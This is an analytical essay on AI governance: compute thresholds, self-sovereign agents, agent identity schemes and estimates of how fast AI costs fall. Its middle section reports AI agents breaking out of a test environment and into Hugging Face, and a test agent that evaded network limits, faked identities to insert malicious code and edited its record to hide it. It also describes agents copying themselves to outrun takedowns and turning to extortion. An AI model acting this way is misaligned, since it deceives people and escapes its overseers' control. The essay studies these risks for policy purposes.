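All this is good evidence that outsiders can see where the leading models come from, but much weaker evidence about everyone else. The 29 per cent of compute outside the five big owners amounts to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 170 clusters of 33,000 chips. Much of it belongs to well-known cloud companies, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals.

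The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones using them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Google and Meta used part of the rest for their own models and part for advertising and search, and cloud companies rented chips to many other customers. Asking five companies for their records would therefore locate most of the chips but reveal only part of what they are used for.

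### A threshold that follows the leaders

Hooker argued that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Compute predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts its abilities, which in turn predict its risk, but each prediction is imprecise. They reply that a compute threshold can be a crude first filter as long as exceeding it triggers only light duties and any stricter measures depend on test results. The EU's AI Act already lets a provider argue that a model above its compute threshold poses no systemic risk. EU law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

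They also think that the filter is hard to cheat. With the methods available at any given time, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model. As methods improve, a regulator could update the threshold by hand, or the law could set it at a fraction of the largest existing model's training compute, such as a tenth.

This second kind of threshold is tied to the largest model, so it would rise as the leading models grow and stop covering older abilities, whereas Barnett's falls to keep covering a fixed ability. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold, then after about ten months a newcomer could match today's best model without crossing the threshold. The design would appeal to a regulator with limited staff because the number of developers to supervise would stay small. Heim and Koessler would,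 however, let regulators override any automatic rule, and they mention that a threshold below the level of the leading models could be justified if society adapts too slowly.

### When the lead does not help

A lead in AI capability matters most in direct competition. A law firm with the better AI system may win a case even if its opponent's system is also excellent. But some harms depend on a model's absolute level of ability. A model that can help somebody make a dangerous pathogen is no less dangerous because a better model exists. The access effect brings that level of ability within more people's reach every year.

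Pilz and colleagues reply that the lead gives defenders time. A company with the best model can look for flaws in widely used software and get them repaired before weaker models can exploit them. Even at a performance ceiling, the company can run many more copies of its model than an attacker can. Governments can use the same months for the preparations Toner proposes and for controls on laboratory equipment.

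This reply is convincing for software flaws that people can find and repair quickly. It is less convincing for biology, where Pilz and colleagues themselves doubt that a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. If attack is that much easier than defence, defenders may need more than a better model and more copies of it.

The delay can also be too short to prepare defences. The 19-month delay in the worked example applies to a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget. A state or large company with a third of that budget would be only about nine months behind, which is little time to stockpile protective equipment or replace a power grid's control systems. If the leader's model parameters were stolen or released, there would be no delay.

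Even with enough time, somebody has to do the defensive work. AI companies may see no profit in defending other people's systems, so governments might have to pay them. Some defences also need legal permission. An AI system that protects a hospital's network needs access to it and may have to act without waiting for a human. One that detects personalised manipulation may have to read private messages.

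The reply is weakest if the danger is that people lose control of the model. The leader could not safely use such a model for defence. If it recognised the problem and stopped, its rivals would catch up, and rising efficiency would let more and more people build similar models. Pilz and colleagues think that leading developers could pause together while few others can build such models, but that a long pause would require worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute, and might still fail. For abilities this dangerous, they suggest that governments prepare ways to restrict development, including moratoria on particular areas of research. Barnett recommends much the same.

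## The view that self-sustaining AI systems will come whatever is monitored

Barnett and Pilz and colleagues mostly write about computing power that has an owner, whom an inspector could visit. Other writers expect self-sovereign agents, which would have no owner in any practical sense. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls their arrival inevitable in the essay *On the Loose* and wants people to prepare for it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also covers these agents in its report *Sovereign Agents*. According to Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026), the report identifies agents that never stop, more than agents that go rogue during a task, as the next big risk.

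### What makes an agent self-sovereign

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, so that it can browse the web, run programs and use online services over many steps. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, applied the word "self-sovereign" to agents that hold the keys to their own cryptocurrency wallets. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define the term more fully. Their self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that obtains the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts online without continuing human participation. It has four properties:

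- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without human oversight in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money and computing power to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

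The agent does not need to be conscious or to choose its own goals. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that can change their methods but not their overall goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, which the developer sets. Ball's summary of the paper goes further, describing operational independence as an AI's ability to decide what it wants to do. An agent with a fixed goal would be easier to build, because a person could supply the goal in a sentence.

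Qu and colleagues divide the path from today's software to such an agent into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks, using accounts and computers that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and earn at least what it costs to run | The host shuts down the machine or account it depends on, however much money it has |
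| 3. Persistent | Start copies on new machines and pass on its keys and memory | Hosts remove copies faster than it starts them, or its source of income dries up |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies, tools and code, and test the revisions | No single party can, though it still has to pay its bills |

The third level depends on whether new copies start faster than hosts remove old ones. Qu and colleagues write this condition for a family of copies to persist as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. A small family can still die out by chance when the condition holds. Suppose that each copy starts two new copies a month on average, and that hosts remove each copy after a month on average. In the standard mathematical model, where copies start and stop independently, the chance that the whole family dies out is (λ_takedown ÷ λ_spawn)^n, where n is the initial number of copies. That chance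 is one in two for a single copy and about one in a thousand for ten. Defenders therefore gain far more by acting early. They also gain from any measure that hits many copies at once, such as a ban by the marketplace where all the copies earn their money, because the copies no longer survive or fail independently.

If an agent buys answers from an AI company, the company can close its account, wherever the rest of the agent's software is running. An agent that runs an open-weight model on rented chips avoids this risk, but it has to find and pay for the chips.

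Qu and colleagues think that the components for all four levels exist, but they list several obstacles to combining them. Most benchmarks set agents one isolated task at a time, so the results are weak evidence of whether an agent could support itself for months while prices and rules change. Online platforms ban automated accounts. People can trick an agent into handing over its money. An agent that revises its own strategy may also make it worse. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, is one of the early attempts. Most agents of this kind have a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty cryptocurrencies, and one change in a platform's policy could end it.

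### What AI agents had done by October 2026

News reports often use "rogue AI" for several different things. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four of them. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or trickery, as human criminals do. Breaking out means leaving the closed environment in which the developer meant to keep the agent. In a full escape, the model itself would be running on computers that its developer does not control. Insider infiltration would be carried out by an AI system that already has a place inside an organisation. Sourbut wrote on 9 October that the first two had happened and the other two were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

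In the best-known case, which involved both of the first two, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI company Hugging Face. Ball points out that the agents' parameters stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have shut them down. On Qu and colleagues' scale, these agents were still at level 1 because OpenAI supplied everything they ran on.

In another case, an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the institute's account. The agent invented several people to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

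Somebody could create a self-sovereign agent without any escape, by setting up an agent with an open-weight model, giving it some money and walking away. Ball reports meeting people, some of them well funded, who intend to do this, either as performance art or because they believe that software can never be unsafe. The lack of a full escape by October 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that self-sovereign agents are a long way off.

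Several critics object to the word "rogue". Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the agents in OpenAI's recent incidents did unexpected things that nobody had restricted, and that the word lets companies avoid responsibility. A security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* similarly argues that inadequate containment, as in the Hugging Face case, is not evidence that an AI chose to escape. People had set a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed some of the usual controls and underestimated the model.

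The critics are right that people were responsible in each of these cases, and "rogue" can obscure that. But Higgins's claim that nothing was restricted does not fit every case. The agent in the British test got round network restrictions, which is how the institute first noticed it, and Techdirt reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face together from one another. Techdirt also dislikes the word "rogue" but takes the incidents seriously. In *Going rogue*, Häggström calls the Hugging Face attack the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of ability.

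The dispute over intent makes little difference to whether self-sovereign agents are possible. A program that somebody has told to stay in business could rent servers and copy itself without wanting anything. If the critics are right that agents do what people tell them, the people who plan to give such an instruction deserve more attention.

### Running costs and the case against a ban

Most software costs almost nothing to copy or run. An advanced AI model is also cheap to copy, but each running copy needs a lot of computation, and so electricity and money. Ball calls this need for computation the only limit on endless self-replication that is intrinsic to AI. People will have to impose nearly every other limit, through technical mechanisms and the institutions that enforce them. This claim concerns very capable agents. Today's agents are also limited by their own mistakes, as the obstacles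 listed by Qu and colleagues show, though better models should make fewer. The intrinsic limit is weakening too, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

The agents would need work to pay for that compute. Ball expects some of them to take small online jobs, but also expects competition among agents to push pay down to subsistence level. Ordinary companies would also push pay down, since a customer could have the same model do the job without paying an independent agent's margin. Crime often pays better, so Ball predicts that many self-sovereign agents will steal, or extort money from people whose secrets they find. Qu and colleagues add that an agent launched for a harmless purpose could drift into crime by adjusting its methods to whatever earns most.

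Ball thinks a ban, the obvious response, would probably make things worse, because it would shut law-abiding agents out of the legal economy and leave crime as their only way to pay for computing power. He compares it to the War on Drugs, which he thinks aggravated the problems it was meant to solve.

The comparison is imperfect because drug users had few legal substitutes, whereas people who want work done by AI can buy it from a company that is answerable for the results, and so would lose little from a ban. The argument also requires that honest work pays well enough for an agent to have something to lose. If pay does fall to subsistence, permission to work legally is a weak incentive.

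### How much "inevitable" proves

Ball regards self-sovereign agents as inevitable for several reasons. Customers want some of the abilities these agents need, and others come with greater intelligence. An agent with almost any long-term objective has reason to protect its money, its computing power and its copies. Nobody can make every AI company align its models well, and some people want to release such agents.

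These are good reasons to expect attempts, but much weaker reasons to expect that the agents will survive for long or become numerous. Ball himself says that operating independently may prove unprofitable, in which case there would be few such agents. Qu and colleagues claim less than Ball. They call self-sovereign agents "a near-term possibility" and argue that central control by cloud companies or governments "affects prevalence, not existence".

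Some writers reject the premise that people have no choice. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes building such systems, as its title states. *Much Ado About Autonomy* distinguishes agents that carry out goals set by people, which are useful now, from agents that originate their own goals, which some enthusiasts consider inevitable. The usefulness of the first kind does not make the second inevitable. However, the agents that Qu and colleagues describe are of the first kind, because a developer gives them their goal. Voluntary restraint also would not bind the people Ball has met.

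In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) attribute an agent's resistance to being overruled to the infrastructure it runs on. People build and operate that infrastructure, and can make it more or less hospitable to such agents. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could spread itself across several providers and countries, and that even a few agents could matter, much as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. But malware and botnets also suggest that a problem can be bearable even if it is impossible to eradicate. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year, but calls it largely manageable.

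The danger from self-sovereign agents depends largely on which models they can use. An agent running an old open-weight model might be little worse than today's malware, while one running a model that Barnett would call catastrophically dangerous might be intolerable. Monitoring could affect which kind appears by delaying the training or release of the most dangerous models, so it could still be useful even if self-sovereign agents are certain to come. Ball draws a different conclusion from their inevitability, finding it plausible that the world needs more open-weight models so that people can defend themselves.

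### Identities for agents

Instead of a ban, Ball proposes that every agent and every human user have a permanent, unique identifier, comparable to an American Social Security number. If an agent works for a person, everyone it deals with should be able to see this, so that the person can be held responsible for negligence or abuse. An agent that works for nobody would have its own identifier and could trade as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and its assets would be frozen.

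Ball would protect anonymous speech and suggests that the system could confirm that a social-media user is human without revealing the user's identity. He would not allow anonymous access to large-scale computing or anonymous orders of synthetic DNA. He would also restrict independent agents' actions in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

Choosing what the identifier should attach to is difficult. Ball considers attaching it to each running copy, or to the model or model family. If it attached to each copy, a blacklisted agent could start a new copy and register it under a new name, much as the agent in the British test considered doing, unless registration were expensive or scarce. Attaching it to the model or family would punish lawful agents for the crimes of others built on the same model. Ball sees an advantage in that, because AI systems that do research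 at AI companies would have a reason to make their successors behave well. This option would also require a reliable way to tell which model an agent runs on, even after somebody has modified the model.

Freezing assets is not straightforward either. According to Qu and colleagues, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the currency's own rules. In practice, exchanges and sellers would have to refuse the money. Qu and colleagues would also let courts seize an agent's funds, but would keep the people who enable or profit from the agent liable. Holding people liable could work at first, because they expect early agents to share their earnings with a developer, whom investigators could trace. It would work less well when no single agent caused the harm. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, observes that liability law is designed for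 cases with an actor, an action and a harm, and that harm arising from thousands of interactions does not fit this pattern.

The scheme depends on many of the same companies as compute monitoring, and a cloud provider that rents large clusters to anonymous customers undermines both. Ball's rule against anonymous large-scale computing is a form of monitoring, so his position differs less from the other two views than the word "inevitable" suggests. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. An agent banned from one platform might then keep operating on another.

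Identity rules can be useful even with gaps in them, whereas a limit on training can fail completely if a single developer evades it. Each marketplace, payment service or cloud company that checks identifiers makes it harder for an unregistered agent to earn or spend money, and an agent that cannot cover its running costs stops. However, the checks would have to come from institutions that do not yet exist. Ball expects an effort led by the US government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes, and thinks a start-up or non-profit that has not yet been founded may build the identity system.

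## How fast the cost of a given ability is falling

How quickly an ability gets cheaper affects Barnett's falling threshold, the head start that Pilz and colleagues describe, and the budget of a self-sovereign agent. Published estimates of the rate range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. They differ partly because some measure the price of using a model, others the compute needed to train one, and others the price of a chip, all of which fall at different speeds.

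### The price of running a model

Companies charge for inference by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The price per token alone is a poor measure of what an answer costs, because a strong model may use thousands of tokens to reason through it. Researchers therefore choose a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and compare the lowest cost of reaching it at different dates.

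*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, tracks the price of achieving a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter. At that rate, it drops to about 8 per cent of its original level in a year, a 13-fold fall. The yearly fall was 16- to 19-fold on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the start of the trend to 2023.

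Their main example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, about 725 times less. The price fell roughly 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins.

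Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of the comparison site Artificial Analysis, always taking the cheapest provider. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model had used when Epoch AI tested it. Then they dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, and fitted the equation

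log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

to the rest. Here *t* is time in years, and logit(score) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where further gains are hard to see. With the score held fixed, the cost changes by a factor of e^β₂ each year. The table gives the yearly fall for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware |
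|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | Too few models | Too few models |

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. The gap between the first two columns of figures therefore roughly measures falling margins, and it is large for mathematics. After the effect of cheaper hardware is removed, a decline of about threefold a year remains. Gundlach and colleagues credit this to algorithms, a term they use broadly to include better training data and distillation.

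The software figure is very uncertain. Its 90 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall in cost. This uncertainty matters because repairing software is closer to the abilities that worry governments than answering exam questions is.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price per token was falling 9- to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use and leave out the market's first years. Like Roodman and Bye, they find that the cost of a level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the weakest.

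These figures follow the cheapest offers, while *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole range of models on sale, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Its method resembles the one statisticians use for computers, whose quality also rises while the list price hardly changes. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 per cent a year, a factor of only 1.7, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. This price did not fall between January and July 2026.

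Zhu's index describes a typical price list, which includes many models that nobody would choose on cost. A small group or an agent on a tight budget would look for the cheapest model that can do the job, so the estimates of 5- to 13-fold are the better guide to what it would pay. Zhu also could not establish any fall in the price per completed task. But the data are too thin to test the 13-fold figure, because the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026 and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's cost records.

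### Why the best models cost more to run

The cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year while old abilities got cheaper, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Newer models are larger and reason for longer. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the total cost rises tenfold. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

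Some of the improvement in benchmark scores therefore comes from higher spending. At a fixed cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Spending made much less difference on the mathematics and software benchmarks, perhaps because developers had improved those skills through extra training, which does not directly make a model more expensive to run.

A self-sovereign agent could thus afford last year's abilities more easily every year and still fall behind a company that pays for the newest ones. This fits the view of Pilz and colleagues that large developers keep their lead in training AI, and applies it to using AI as well.

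### Why estimates for training run from threefold to 60-fold

Nobody publishes a price for training a model to a given ability, so researchers infer it from past models. The low end of the range that Barnett cites matches the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8- to 5.3-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and reason.

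Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *C*, for 179 models. They related it to training compute, *F*, by the equation

C = k · ln F + b

where *k* is how much capability extra compute buys and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values, Δb = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, give e^1.77, or about sixfold a year.

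The weak point is *k*, which was estimated from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. When *k* is small, extra compute seems to improve performance little, so the equation attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. Using only Llama 2 gives a fourfold yearly fall, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold one. Across the three families, the yearly factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50.

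Both estimates are meant to isolate the contribution of better algorithms. Forecasters want that number because it helps them predict how far the leading models will advance on a given amount of compute. Matching an existing model is easier than advancing the leading ones, because the ability is already known to be possible, some of the methods may be public, and the existing model can help train the new one.

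The usual way to measure this catching up has four steps:

1. Choose a score.
2. Find the model that had reached it with the least training compute at each date.
3. Fit a line through these record-holders.
4. Repeat for other scores and average the results.

For models from 2023 to 2025, scored on Artificial Analysis's average of ten benchmarks, the method gives a yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given score of 16-fold at the median score level and almost 60-fold as a weighted average. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that such rates are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which is a fall of about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model costs more to run on the same tests because it writes much longer answers, which offsets part of the saving in training.

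The catch-up figure has serious weaknesses. The rates for individual score levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Record-holders are also the models whose training compute is most likely to be underestimated, and a couple of wrong entries once pushed the average to about 200-fold. Critics object that some of the starting models, such as xAI's Grok 3, used an unusual amount of compute for their ability, so later models could easily match them with less. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowers the average to 44-fold but does not change the median. Later models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. A cautious estimate is about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

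Changing only the target score can greatly change such estimates. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy but every 0.7 months at 88 per cent.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence that the low and high figures can both be right. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam. A regression separated the effect of compute from the effects of the release date, the developer and the individual model. Algorithmic progress shared by all developers cut the compute requirement 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, or about 3.5-fold a year.

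Mertens and colleagues also looked at the smallest model that scored a modest 15 per cent, after correcting for lucky guesses. The compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over the 26 months from January 2023, that is about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. The faster rate depends on a few unusually efficient small models and concerns a low level of ability, so it would be rash to apply it to a model that could help with a cyberattack.

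Compute mattered far more for the best models, accounting for 80 to 90 per cent of their performance. Their training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. This suggests that better algorithms mainly help other developers match what earlier models could do, and that surpassing the best models still takes more chips.

### What distillation and data contribute

Distillation, one of Hooker's arguments against thresholds, explains some of the difference between the rates. Suppose a teacher model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and its student reaches the same score with 10^23. In a catch-up estimate, this counts as a hundredfold saving. But a developer starting from scratch would have to train both models, so would save no compute.

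Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their sixfold estimate because they wanted to relate a model's ability to the compute used in its own training run. Including them makes more sense in a study of how abilities spread, since a small developer will use whatever teacher models are available. Companies often do not disclose whether a model was distilled from another, so in practice distilled models are hard to separate from others.

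The catch-up rate therefore depends partly on what the leading companies allow. A group that can download a strong model, or buy enough of its answers, gets the full saving. A state that could do neither would have to rely on better algorithms and its own data, so its costs would fall at closer to the lower rates.

Data can make a similar difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a large comparison of training datasets in which the researchers claim a tenfold gain in efficiency for their own selection of web text. Most older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of three of one another. A developer can also choose data that resembles the test, which raises the score more than the underlying ability.

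Much of this know-how belongs to particular companies. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft turned compute into exam scores about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were about 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The causes may include better data, teacher models and good engineering, but also tuning for the test. If the useful part of this know-how leaked, small developers could save a lot of compute without anybody inventing anything new.

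### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained small language models, removed modern components one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 they would have given if their separate savings had multiplied. Even with published estimates for the improvements they had not tested, the total factor stayed below 100.

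Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they varied the scale of training. The LSTM, the standard design for language models before the transformer, falls further behind as training runs get larger. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The researchers extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the scale of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that switching to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 350, and that better balancing model size and the amount of data reduces it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold progress they could reconstruct.

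The extrapolation is very long, because the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. Hardly anyone has tried to optimise LSTMs at large scale, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began to train models for long reasoning.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from better algorithms than small ones. In a run of 10^16 FLOP, the algorithmic gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips. But one H100 at 40 per cent of its top speed finishes a run that small in 25 seconds. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone own without registration, could perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in less than a month, and the large gains have already appeared at that scale. A group with a few dozen chips can use a transformer as well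 as anyone, so the finding does little to reduce concern about such a group.

Scale matters more for methods that nobody has found yet. If the next big improvement helps only above 10^26 FLOP, a small developer could not use it in training and would be unlikely to discover it. It might even look harmful in a small experiment. Small developers could still download or distil the models that large developers build with it.

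A limit on training runs might also slow the search for better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues list regulation among the possible causes of such a slowdown. Barnett's threshold could then fall more slowly than past trends imply, though improvements that work at any scale would continue.

Some weak evidence points the other way. In data from Mertens and colleagues, companies that focused on smaller models seemed to use compute more efficiently, perhaps because experiments at that size are cheaper to repeat, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

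A single yearly rate can also mislead if gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that activate only part of the network for each token. The series' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison yearly progress is zero. A regulator who wanted to lower a threshold as algorithms improve would have to decide which older method to compare them with.

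### Chips and electricity

Hardware improves much more slowly than software on either reading of the Epoch AI estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. They take it to mean that the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by 30 per cent a year, so they divide the price trend by 1.43 to isolate algorithmic progress. The title of the Epoch AI page they cite instead gives a 30 per cent yearly improvement in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 on that basis would leave about 3.5-fold a year for algorithms. Performance per dollar would then double in about two years and eight months, somewhat longer than in the period before 2021 that Pilz and colleagues studied.

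The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its publications. Both totals include growth from the sale of more chips, so they do not give a price trend. The difference between them suggests that new chips have improved more for inference than their arithmetic speed indicates. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress in the price of inference may therefore be better hardware.

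Energy efficiency improves at a similar pace to price. At full load, the A100 performs about 0.78 trillion operations per second per watt. The H100, released about two years later, performs about 1.41 trillion, an improvement of roughly a third per year. Efficiency also depends on the choice of chip. At the largest data centres of late 2026, the computing equipment draws between about 810 watts per H100-equivalent, at Stargate Abilene, and about 1,270, at New Carlisle.

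Better models also save energy. Gundlach and colleagues cite measurements in which the work a model does per unit of energy rose 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 on unchanged hardware, or about 1.8-fold a year. But the electricity needed for a training run of fixed size falls only as fast as chips improve, which helps anyone looking for an undeclared data centre.

### What the figures leave out

All the estimates for models use benchmark scores as a stand-in for ability. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none, including the two at the top of its capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. If scores had always exaggerated ability by the same amount, the estimated rate of decline would still be correct. It would be too high if newer models' scores exaggerate more, either because the test questions were in their training data or because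 their developers optimised for the test.

Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine benchmarks that allowed a check. Removing those six left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, but under two of three statistical treatments it roughly halved the part of the price fall that comes from better models. People can therefore agree on which model is better and still be badly wrong about how much cheaper a given ability has become.

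Prices also differ from costs. A company can lower its price by accepting a smaller margin, or sell at a loss while its investors cover the difference. Zhu could see only list prices, and large customers often get discounts. These reductions don't help an operator that runs a model on its own machines and pays the full cost of chips and electricity. The trend for open-weight models, a little under fivefold a year, is probably the best guide to how fast that operator's costs fall.

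Chip shortages can push costs up. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. During a shortage, the rent for a chip can rise even as new chips do more for each dollar of their list price. Better algorithms can more than make up for this. If rents doubled in a year while the compute requirement fell threefold, a training run would still cost a third less. A shortage may hurt small customers more by leaving them with no chips to rent than by raising rents, because cloud companies have little reason to serve them before buyers who want a hundred thousand chips.

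## What it takes to run a capable AI system on one's own hardware

Running a large model independently mainly requires memory. The computer has to keep the model's parameters where its processors can read them quickly, and the best open-weight models are too big for the memory of any single AI chip. Processing power is less of a constraint, because many recent models use only a few per cent of their parameters for each token.

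### From parameters to chips

The memory a model's parameters take up is their number multiplied by the size of each one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). They would take up 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, or 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

Storing parameters in fewer bits usually reduces a model's ability somewhat, as the cloud company DigitalOcean explains. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI limited this loss in Kimi K3, the version before K3.1 Pro, by using 4-bit parameters during the later stages of training. The two versions have the same number of parameters, so K3's hardware needs are a good guide to K3.1 Pro's. K3's files take up 1,561 gigabytes, according to Spheron, another cloud company.

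K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its parameters belong to 896 blocks, called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*. Including the parts that are always in use, 104 billion parameters are active for each token. Each token therefore takes roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP, with one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Using all 2.8 trillion parameters would take 27 times as much computation. The machine still has to hold every expert, because the next token may need different ones.

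The active parameters also limit speed. At 4 bits each, they take up 52 gigabytes, which the chips must read from memory for every token. AMD lists a top reading speed of 8 terabytes a second for its MI355X chip, so eight of them could produce at most about 1,200 tokens a second for a single user. Actual speeds are lower, partly because the chips have to exchange results. A provider can use each reading of the parameters for several users' requests at once, but someone who runs the model alone has no other users' requests to combine.

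### What the chips cost

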